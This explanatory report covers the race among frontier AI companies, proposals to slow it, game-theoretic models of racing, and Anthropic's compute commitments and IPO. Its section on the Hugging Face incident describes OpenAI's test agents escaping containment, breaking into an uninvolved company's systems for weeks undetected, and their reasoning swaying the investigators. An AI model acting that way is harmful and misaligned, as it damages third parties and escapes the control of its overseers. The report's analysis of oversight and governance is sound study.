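# Slowing the race between AI companies without merging them

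## The race among AI companies and the proposals to slow it

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They compete for the same customers, investors and researchers, and a company that spends three more months testing a model gives its rivals three months to catch up or pull ahead. Racing means speeding up development, or cutting safety work, because of what rivals may do. A company that skips a test because its engineers think the test is worthless may be reckless, but it is not racing, and no change in its rivals' behaviour would make it more careful. A company can also race against a competitor that has paused development, if it cannot tell that the competitor has paused.

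The most drastic proposal is consolidation, merging one country's leading developers into a single private or state-run organization. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a pledge in that direction from OpenAI's charter. If a careful project with the right values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people across most kinds of work) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Less drastic proposals keep the companies separate and try to change what they may do, what they know about each other, or the consequences they face for rushing.

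A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The number of frontier developers in late 2026 depends on how close to that level a company must be to count. David Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote in a post of 13 September that Anthropic and OpenAI hold a duopoly by market share, revenue growth and model capability. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also expects other companies to struggle to catch those two. A wider count includes Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and perhaps Microsoft, which now develops its own models. Chinese developers are further behind, and Alberto thinks they are too far behind to overtake American companies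 that slowed down.

The effect of an agreement between the two leading AI companies depends on how many frontier developers there are. If there are only two, the agreement covers nearly the whole frontier, but if there are six, it leaves out several companies that could catch up while the leaders waited.

### The Hugging Face incident and the staff letter

An accident did more than any other event to make slowing the AI race a live political question in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, programs that choose and take a long series of steps on a computer without a person approving each one. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test and tried to keep them off the internet. They got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI technology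 and had no part in the test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

OpenAI let three researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the attack by its AI agents. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the company limited the inquiry to the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months, and allowed the researchers into its offices for only a few days. METR, which wrote a 91-page report, also relied on AI models to analyse what the agents had done, and its chief scientist said that the agents' own reasoning often swayed them.

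The incident is weak evidence about racing, since a company with no rivals could also run a careless test. It did show that a leading developer could lose control of its own agents for weeks without knowing it. Anthropic and Meta reported similar but smaller incidents.

On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the main AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website lists 1,171 signatories, while *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives a higher number. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and several of Anthropic's founders. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US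 government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that no company would slow down first because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

This testimony comes from people in a position to know, but it is also convenient for the executives among them, because it excuses them for carrying on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped with the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

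The prisoner's dilemma in that headline is a situation in which each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had held back. The label may be too pessimistic. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a market-leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. If the company means this, it is not in a prisoner's dilemma, because in one it would keep racing even after its rivals had stopped. It needs assurance that the others will stop too, and inspections can provide some. It is harder to say whether the company would keep its word if it were close to winning.

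### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Two developments had changed his mind over the preceding months. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and the staff letter rests on the same concern. The Hugging Face incident also suggested to him that a more capable swarm of agents, no better behaved, could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm.

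He uses "pacing" to mean developing AI more slowly than is possible so that safety work can keep up. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to align their models (make them behave as their makers and users intend) and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models do show such behaviour, so he thinks researchers would learn something useful from an extra year or two. This is his main argument for acting now, and it implies that any slowdown should be judged by what researchers do with the time.

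The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

1. Embedded evaluators. An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a company. Evaluators from bodies such as METR would check that a developer keeps to its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone, and he wants governments to require it of the rest.
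2. Democratic coordination. Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Amodei wants a narrow waiver from it.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies would try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with close attention to whether anyone could verify compliance.

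In a later passage of his essay, which The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes, Amodei calls regulating all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, because it reaches companies that will not cooperate voluntarily.

Amodei is also an interested party. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it. The company is preparing to list its shares, has had two profitable quarters in a row and talks of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader. That does not make his argument wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules and check them.

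### The first replies

Most of Amodei's competitors agreed with him, some more concretely than others. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. A day later he disagreed with Amodei on the law, saying OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work. OpenAI had already interrupted training of its newest model for about two weeks that summer. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, The Indian Express' collection of the replies, records no commitment from him beyond that. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details were unfinished, and pointed to his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body, which would write test protocols and work with federal agencies and the national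 laboratories on security testing.

Smaller companies saw the plan differently. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, asked why a few dominant Silicon Valley firms should set the world's safety rules, and called the plan a cartel under another name.

Sacks told the two leaders to go ahead and slow down. In a post that Townhall reproduces, he argued that they *are* the frontier, so they can slow it whenever they like. He also argued that they have selfish reasons to do so, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to enormous liability, and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. He saw the request for an antitrust exemption and a regulatory approval process as a bid to capture the regulator. His point about liability is serious, and if he is right about it, companies already bear more of the risk than the staff letter implies.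 The rest of his argument has a gap, because either company would give the other the lead by slowing alone. Sacks advises them "to agree not to build it", but an agreement between competitors is what raises the antitrust question.

President Trump rejected the idea on 14 September. He posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. CBS News could not establish which powers he meant (*Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Trump cited competition with China as his reason, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Vice President Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt to him like a Trojan horse. China's Foreign Ministry rejected attempts to curb the country's technological development after Amodei called for continued restrictions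 on Chinese access to advanced AI technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*.

### Six sources of racing

These quarrels mix up several different pressures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. There are six.

1. Lead prize: the revenue, customers and position that a company gains by being ahead of its rivals. The $30 trillion market that Anthropic describes is an example of how large a company may think the prize is.
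2. Uncounted risk: the part of the danger that falls on others, which a company therefore leaves out of its own reckoning. Hugging Face suffered the break-in, though OpenAI ran the test.
3. Capital pressure: the need to show progress in order to raise money, support a share price or pay for computing power already on order. When a slower build-out looked possible on 14 September, stocks slipped in morning trading, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026).
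4. Talent pressure: the need to look like the leader in order to hire and keep researchers. A company that announced a slowdown alone might lose staff to a rival that was still training larger models.
5. Doubt about rivals: not knowing what competitors are building, or whether they keep their promises. The company that would pause only if others "verifiably" paused is describing this doubt.
6. Outside rivals: developers, foreign or domestic, whom a given rule or agreement does not bind. For an agreement among American companies, every Chinese developer is one.

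Companies have some control over the capital pressure they face. Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* reports that Altman said OpenAI would wait until the following year to go public while it focused on safety. The delay suggests that he expected a listing to interfere with that work.

### The options, and how to judge them

Seven kinds of remedy are under discussion.

- Consolidation would merge a country's leading developers, so that they no longer had one another to outrun.
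- Permission to cooperate would give companies a safe harbor, a legal assurance that conduct of a defined kind will not count as unlawful, so that they could agree on safety measures.
- Brokered commitments, such as the White House Accord, are promises that several companies make together at a government's urging.
- Standards and tests would set a safety floor, a minimum of safety work or performance that no developer may go below, and a shared way of measuring it.
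- Approval would bar a company from releasing a model until a regulator had agreed.
- Speed limits would cap by law how fast developers may advance, through a common rule, which is one limit or duty that binds every developer in a market at the same time.
- Liability would make developers pay for the harm that their models do to other people, with compulsory insurance to ensure that the money is there.

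The test for each proposal is which of the six sources it weakens, and how. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, by collective agreement, because an auditor they share finds that any one of their models has failed, or because the law requires it. Under public pressure alone, a company may doubt that its rivals will pause too. A shared auditor reduces that doubt. A legal duty also reaches developers that would never have signed an agreement, but only within the country that passes the law. A proposal can also weaken one source while strengthening another. For example, some lawmakers fear that the antitrust waiver would entrench the largest companies, which would make the lead more valuable.

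The test is simple to apply to Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators. They address companies' doubts about their rivals by giving an outsider enough access to confirm that a company does what it promised. This can reassure a competitor only if the outsider is free to look where it wants and report what it finds. When METR's researchers were at OpenAI in July and August, however, OpenAI decided which week they could study and how long they could stay. Even with full access, evaluators do not reduce the reward for leading, and they cannot report on a developer that does not let them in.

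## Why companies race: models of speed, prizes and shared risk

The lead prize and uncounted risk are the easiest of the six sources of racing to put into numbers. Researchers have built several economic models around them, using small sets of equations to describe what companies would choose under stated conditions. Simple arithmetic is enough to show the basic mechanism.

### Two companies and a market worth 100

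Suppose two companies serve a market worth 100. If both develop carefully, each gets 50. If one speeds up while the other stays careful, the fast company gets 80 and the careful one gets 20, but the fast company's speed creates a 5% chance of a disaster that destroys both. The fast company can then expect 76 (95% of 80) and the careful one 19. If both speed up, they split the market evenly, the chance of disaster is about 10%, and each can expect 45.

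| Risk per fast company | Rival is careful: stay careful / speed up | Rival is fast: stay careful / speed up |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 / 76 | 19 / 45 |
| 40%, if the two risks add up | 50 / 48 | 12 / 10 |
| 40%, if the two risks are independent | 50 / 48 | 12 / 18 |

At 5%, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, so both speed up and each expects 45, although each could have expected 50 if neither had sped up.

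The result depends on the lead prize. If speed won no extra customers, a company that sped up alone would expect 47.5 instead of 50, so it would have no reason to speed up. Ignoring the risk to others hardly changes a company's choice if a disaster would hurt only the two companies. The fast company's 5% risk of disaster lowers its careful rival's expected payoff by 1, and a company that counted that loss would still prefer 75 to 50. But if the disaster also did 1,000 worth of damage to everyone else, the expected damage would be 50, and a company that had to pay for it would expect only 26 from speeding up alone.

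At a risk of 40% per fast company, speeding up is no longer the better choice against a careful rival. Against a fast rival, the better choice depends on how the two risks combine. If they add up to 80%, care is better there too, so the dilemma is completely reversed and each company does better by being careful whatever its rival does. If they are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 64%, and speeding up is still better against a fast rival. Each company then wants to do whatever the other does, so both may stay careful or both may race, depending on what each expects of the other. The company that told Lawfare it would pause if its competitors verifiably did so seems to believe it is in this position. With independent risks, care is the better choice against any rival only when the risk per fast company is above 60%.

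### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of this problem for any number of teams. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also differ from the two companies above in how much they mind losing, which the paper calls enmity. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

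The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Giving up a little safety then raises a team's chance of winning by the same small amount however many rivals it has. The extra danger matters to the team only if it wins, which happens less often with more rivals, so teams give up more safety as the number of rivals grows. With full enmity and a capability range no wider than the range of safety, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

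In most of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues examine, more teams means more danger. Adding teams can reduce the danger, however, when each team knows its own capability but not anyone else's. Only weak teams then take risks, because strong ones expect to win without them, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. If enmity is one half and capability counts for much more than safety (a range five times as wide), the formula gives a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five. These percentages depend on a score that nobody has measured in a real company, so only the direction of the change is informative.

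### What a month of delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much faster companies move as rivals than they would acting together, and how much of the difference comes from each source. In the model, three companies each divide their own computing power among serving customers (45% in the baseline), research that makes AI more capable (50%), and safety research (5%). The companies choose only the share for capability research, and safety stays at 5%.

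The race runs from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months, and AI makes research up to ten times as productive along the way. A company that cuts its research share from 50% to 25% therefore finishes only about four months later, after 22.1 months instead of 18.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs. It has two parts. State hazard comes from having an AI of a given capability in use, and it builds up with every month. Step hazard comes from training something stronger whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with every advance. Safety knowledge, written S, shrinks both:

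hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

A year of safety research at the baseline share adds 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. If H is the total hazard over the whole race, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. An H of 1.39 gives a 75% probability.

Delay lowers this total because the companies reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but raises it because they spend more months there. Gan calls the net reduction from one more month of delay the value of a month. At a 50% research share it is 8.3% a month, meaning that one more month would lower H by 0.083. If safety research taught nothing, the value would be negative at every speed, and neither rivals nor a united industry would slow down. Gan's result therefore depends on the same claim as Amodei's main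 argument for acting now, which is that researchers could learn something useful from an extra year or two.

A company accepts another month of delay only if its value exceeds what the month costs. For an industry acting as one, the only cost is that the profits come later, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A single company among three counts just a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so the reduction has to be three times as large before it seems worthwhile, or 0.75%. Delay also costs the company ground in the contest for the lead prize. In the model, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, and a company a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third. The full hurdle is:

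hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the sensitivity of the contest to arriving early (0.075 a month), and π is the winner's share of the industry's final value (one half). With three companies, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle for an industry acting together.

In one model, racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interest, they put in 0.06%, which is close to a halt, take 69 months and face a 6% chance. If the rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, it can lower the chance of catastrophe only to 47%.

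Gan then removes the two forces one at a time. Without the contest, companies that still ignore two thirds of the hazard use 0.33% of their computing power for research, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if the companies first start to count all the hazard they cause, and the contest stays, the chance falls to 33% and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the hazard gives every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times the weight it would if it counted all of it.

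| Share of the gap explained | Contest removed first | Uncounted risk removed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, 75% catastrophe probability at full speed | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| Uncounted risk, 75% | 9% | 61% | 35% |
| Contest, 25% catastrophe probability at full speed | 69% | 20% | 44% |
| Uncounted risk, 25% | 31% | 80% | 56% |

Gan took the most important inputs from elsewhere or assumed them. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. So does the estimate that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to about 40%, which he used to derive how fast safety research reduces the risk. He assumed the 50% research share, the size of the prize and the discount rate, then solved for the contest sensitivity that would make companies choose 50%. The model therefore shows how fierce the contest between AI companies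 must be if they really do race that hard when the danger is that great, but it isn't evidence that the contest is fierce. The 69 months is a result of the model and depends on all of these choices.

The model stops fitting when the danger is small. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, discounting and uncounted risk are enough to push companies past the 50% share, and the contest isn't needed to explain it. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those answers don't assume a full-speed race, so they should be lower than the full-speed figure Gan needs. But someone who thinks the danger is that small even at full speed has little reason to accept that the lead prize explains most of the problem.

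Another limit is that Gan's version of uncounted risk covers only the losses a catastrophe would cause the other companies. The model leaves out losses to everyone else, both when companies race and when they follow a common rule, so a speed that suits the companies jointly could still be too fast for the rest of the world.

### More companies, and open source

Having more companies raises both parts of the hurdle, because each company bears a smaller fraction of the hazard and has more rivals to win the prize from. In Gan's calibration, the hurdle is 5.0% a month with two companies, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The research share rises from 11% to 50% to 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. On these numbers, it matters a good deal whether Sacks is right that the frontier is a duopoly.

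These figures assume that the total danger is the same however many companies share it. If each new company adds its own danger instead, the incentive to compete is strongest with three companies, and individual research shares can fall after that. Total risk still rises from one company to five in every case Gan calculates.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In their model, companies share a fixed pool of resources, and each divides its part between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three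 work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The two models differ on how rivals respond when one company is careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, whether competitors slow down depends on the size of the prize, and one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all companies.

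Gan's most surprising result is that companies would slow to the same pace as under the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. They would all work from one shared frontier, so no company could get ahead, and none would hurry to pay for an advance that its competitors would get on the same day. Each company's research would also move everyone's frontier, so each would weigh the whole shared hazard against its own small gain from earlier profits.

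Actual open-source releases fall far short of this. A company that publishes after six months keeps a six-month head start, which brings back part of the contest, and companies also hold research back. Gan leaves out outside rivals such as foreign developers, who can use published findings too. His hazard covers loss of control over AI, but not deliberate misuse by people who download it. I would read the result as an explanation of why secrecy makes the lead prize so valuable, and as a much weaker case for publishing everything.

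### When restraint can last

In Gan's model, each company picks one research share and keeps it for the whole race, but real companies watch each other and react. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. There is no risk as long as the leader's capability stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it exceeds that level, a disaster can end both companies' profits, and the disaster becomes more likely as the gap grows. In this model, pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety knowledge does.

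Which behaviour lasts depends on how dangerous a race would be, which Fudenberg and Koh measure with one number, the effective hazard. Suppose a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of full speed. Racing then adds half a unit more capability per period than pacing. Each company's profits grow faster than if both paced, by 0.5 (half of 2 − 1) if both race, or by 1 (half of 2) for a company that races alone. These two gains divide the possible values of the effective hazard into three regions.

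- Below 0.5, only racing lasts. The danger costs the companies less than they gain by advancing together, so both prefer the race to pacing.
- Between 0.5 and 1, either behaviour can last. Both companies would be better off pacing, but neither wants to slow down against a rival that keeps racing.
- Above 1, pacing lasts and all-out racing does not, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival races on.

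In the low-danger region, neither company wants an agreement to slow down, so legally permitting one would change nothing. The race might still be far too dangerous for the public, whose losses do not appear in the companies' profits.

In the middle region, the obstacle to slowing down can be small. In one case that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, a leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it keeps racing too. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader reject the slowdown, though credible assurance that its rival would also slow down would be worth much more to it.

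Faster safety research lowers the danger and leaves companies less to gain from racing ahead of safety. If safety advanced at nine tenths of full speed, the borders in the example would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. If pacing starts late, with capability already far beyond the safety line, the leader keeps racing even in the regions where pacing can last, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

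*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much darker conclusion about high danger. It describes a "suicide region" in which companies invest and deploy as fast as they can, even though they expect to lose by doing so and even when the shared risk is existential. Its conclusion differs from Fudenberg and Koh's largely because of what the loser gets. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that the winner takes a large prize and later arrivals get little, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model the company that falls behind goes on earning. Likewise, if the careful company in the two-company example got nothing instead of 20, it would have nothing to protect by staying careful against a fast rival, and no risk short of certainty would make it slow down. So a market is easier to slow when the second and third companies can still earn money than when only the winner can.

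Fudenberg and Koh also model companies that can hide their progress. A rival sees an AI system only when the company deploys it, after a fixed delay. A company that has promised to pace can therefore race in secret during the delay and keep its lead, even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. As before, companies cannot sustain pacing when danger is low and can when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. The delay represents doubt about rivals in the model, and Fudenberg and Koh name embedded evaluators as a way to shorten it.

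In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams that know each other's capabilities are in more danger than teams that know nothing, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety precautions to stay ahead. The results differ because their teams choose once and cannot respond to what the others do later. An evaluator's report can therefore slow a race if competitors have promised to limit their speed and would react to a breach. Without such a promise, news that a rival is two months behind could make the leader hurry.

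There is little evidence on whether people behave like the companies in these models. In an experiment by Domingos and Han, summarised in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), two players repeatedly chose between slow, safe development and faster, unsafe development. The player ahead at the end won a prize but could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the number of unsafe choices the player had made, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. Theory predicts that the most common strategy is to always choose unsafe development at 10%, to start unsafe and then copy the opponent at 60%, and to start safe and then copy at 90%. The experiment found no clear difference between 60% and 90%. Players' later choices were instead associated with what the opponent had just done, whether they were ahead or behind, and their own first choice.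 Only the winner faced the risk, so the game tests the effect of a prize for leading but not of shared danger. Still, the results suggest that a race, once started, depends less on the exact size of the risk than the models imply.

### The case that competition makes AI safer

Some officials think rivalry is part of the solution. Teresa Ribera, the European Union's competition chief, argued in New York on 17 September that competition mitigates the risks of AI (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). In the European Commission's published text of her speech, she called antitrust enforcement the "first line of defence in keeping markets open and contestable". Sacks offered a mechanism, writing that customers already avoid AI that behaves unpredictably. A company that cuts corners would then lose business to a more careful one.

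The two-company example can accommodate this. The fast company took 80 because customers wanted the more capable product. If enough of them preferred the careful company's product, the reward for speed would shrink. At a risk of 5%, once the fast company's share against a careful rival falls to 52 or less, care is the better choice whatever the other company does, so competition leads both companies to be careful, as its defenders expect.

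None of the models by Armstrong and colleagues, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh includes customers who care about safety, so they could not have shown this effect. Armstrong's teams can improve their chance of winning only by cutting safety, Gan's prize depends on arrival dates, and Fudenberg and Koh's profits depend on capability. These results are therefore no evidence that customers fail to reward careful companies, but they do show how strong that reward would have to be. In Gan's baseline, it would have to offset most of a hurdle 33 times as high as the industry's own.

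The models also contain two situations in which rivals behave well without help from customers. In Armstrong's exception, teams keep their capabilities private and capability matters much more than risk-taking, so adding competitors reduces the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's high-danger region, profit-seeking companies pace themselves without a government. But they do so because they fear a disaster that would end their own profits, and a company with no rivals would share that fear.

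Whether customers can push AI companies to be careful depends on the kind of harm. A bank that buys AI that leaks less data suffers fewer leaks, so it has a reason to pay more if it can tell the suppliers apart before it buys. A catastrophe that struck everyone would hurt the careful company's customers as much as the fast company's, so paying extra for caution would give them almost no protection. The break-in at Hugging Face falls between these cases. It damaged one identifiable company, but nothing that company bought or refused to buy could have made OpenAI's test more careful.

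## Investors, shares and staff as pressures on release dates

A company in Gan's model can cut its research from half its computing power to almost nothing and lose only some time and some of its chance at the prize. Real companies have less freedom because they order computing power years ahead, sell shares at prices that assume fast growth, and pay their staff partly in those shares. These arrangements create capital pressure and talent pressure, which can hurry a release even when managers would rather wait.

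### Where the two listings stand

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Analysts thought in June that going first could be decisive, because investors might not want to buy into two large AI IPOs at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. AI companies therefore had some reason to race to list their shares.

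Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. It published the prospectus, known as an S-1, on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Six suppliers and investors, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, put in another $26 billion privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed on the first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price.

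OpenAI has delayed its IPO to the first half of 2027. It is also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

Altman tied the delay of OpenAI's IPO to safety and called September an "ill-advised moment to go public". *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that markets were not the reason. But OpenAI was already considering a delay to 2027 in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, and *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Safety may have been a second reason or just a better-sounding one, so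 the delay is weak evidence that OpenAI gave up money for caution.

### From computing power ordered to models released

Anthropic's prospectus makes it possible to follow capital pressure from one end to the other. An amended version of 2 November puts the company's commitments to purchases and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. The five deals with the largest stated amounts, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists them, look like this when spread evenly over their terms:

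| Supplier | Amount | Term | Average per year | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5bn | into 2029 | $37.2bn at full delivery | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Broadcom | about $161.2bn | five-year leases | $32.2bn | No, except on default |
| Google | at least $114.5bn | to July 2033 | $15.6bn | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110bn | to April 2036 | $11.0bn | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
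| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | to May 2033 | $6.8bn | Only on breach or for undelivered capacity |

Together they cost about $103 billion a year, excluding several other large deals. Payments start lower and rise as suppliers deliver the capacity.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace. In the second quarter, it made an operating profit with $2.08 in revenue for every dollar spent on computing. Keeping that ratio with $103 billion of computing would take about $214 billion in revenue a year, more than three times the third-quarter pace. A lower ratio would be enough if the company accepted thinner margins, but revenue would still have to exceed $103 billion to cover salaries as well as computing.

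Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute, but its customers have made no matching commitment. Around 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver. The company wrote that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects growth to slow. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, slower growth than expected could strain its cash and raise the risk of default.

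The last link, from revenue to releases, is the hardest to prove. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 140% between the first and second quarters and by 47% between the second and third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi attributes the slowdown mostly to users disliking several Anthropic models and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra, and adds that business use may dip in summer. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 70% over the same quarter. Brockman, OpenAI's president, credited years of work on business customers rather than any single product, but he also said that OpenAI had struggled early in 2026 against Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic released two cheaper and stronger models in September, and thezvi expects the newer one, Opus 5.5, to restore its growth.

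A company with fixed bills and customers who can easily switch has good reason to keep releasing, but Anthropic may have some room to slow down. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate for a year, it would take in about $68 billion, nearly as much as the $69.8 billion falling due. It could cover wages, sales and other costs from the $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments it held on 30 September, even before the listing added about $79 billion. Anthropic has also had more demand than it can serve, while at least two thirds of its computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude. Moving some of that capacity to customers would bring in money during a slowdown, provided the customers stayed.

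A pause of a few months is therefore affordable, but one of two or three years might not be, with payments climbing past $100 billion. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so each order is partly a bet on models it has not yet built.

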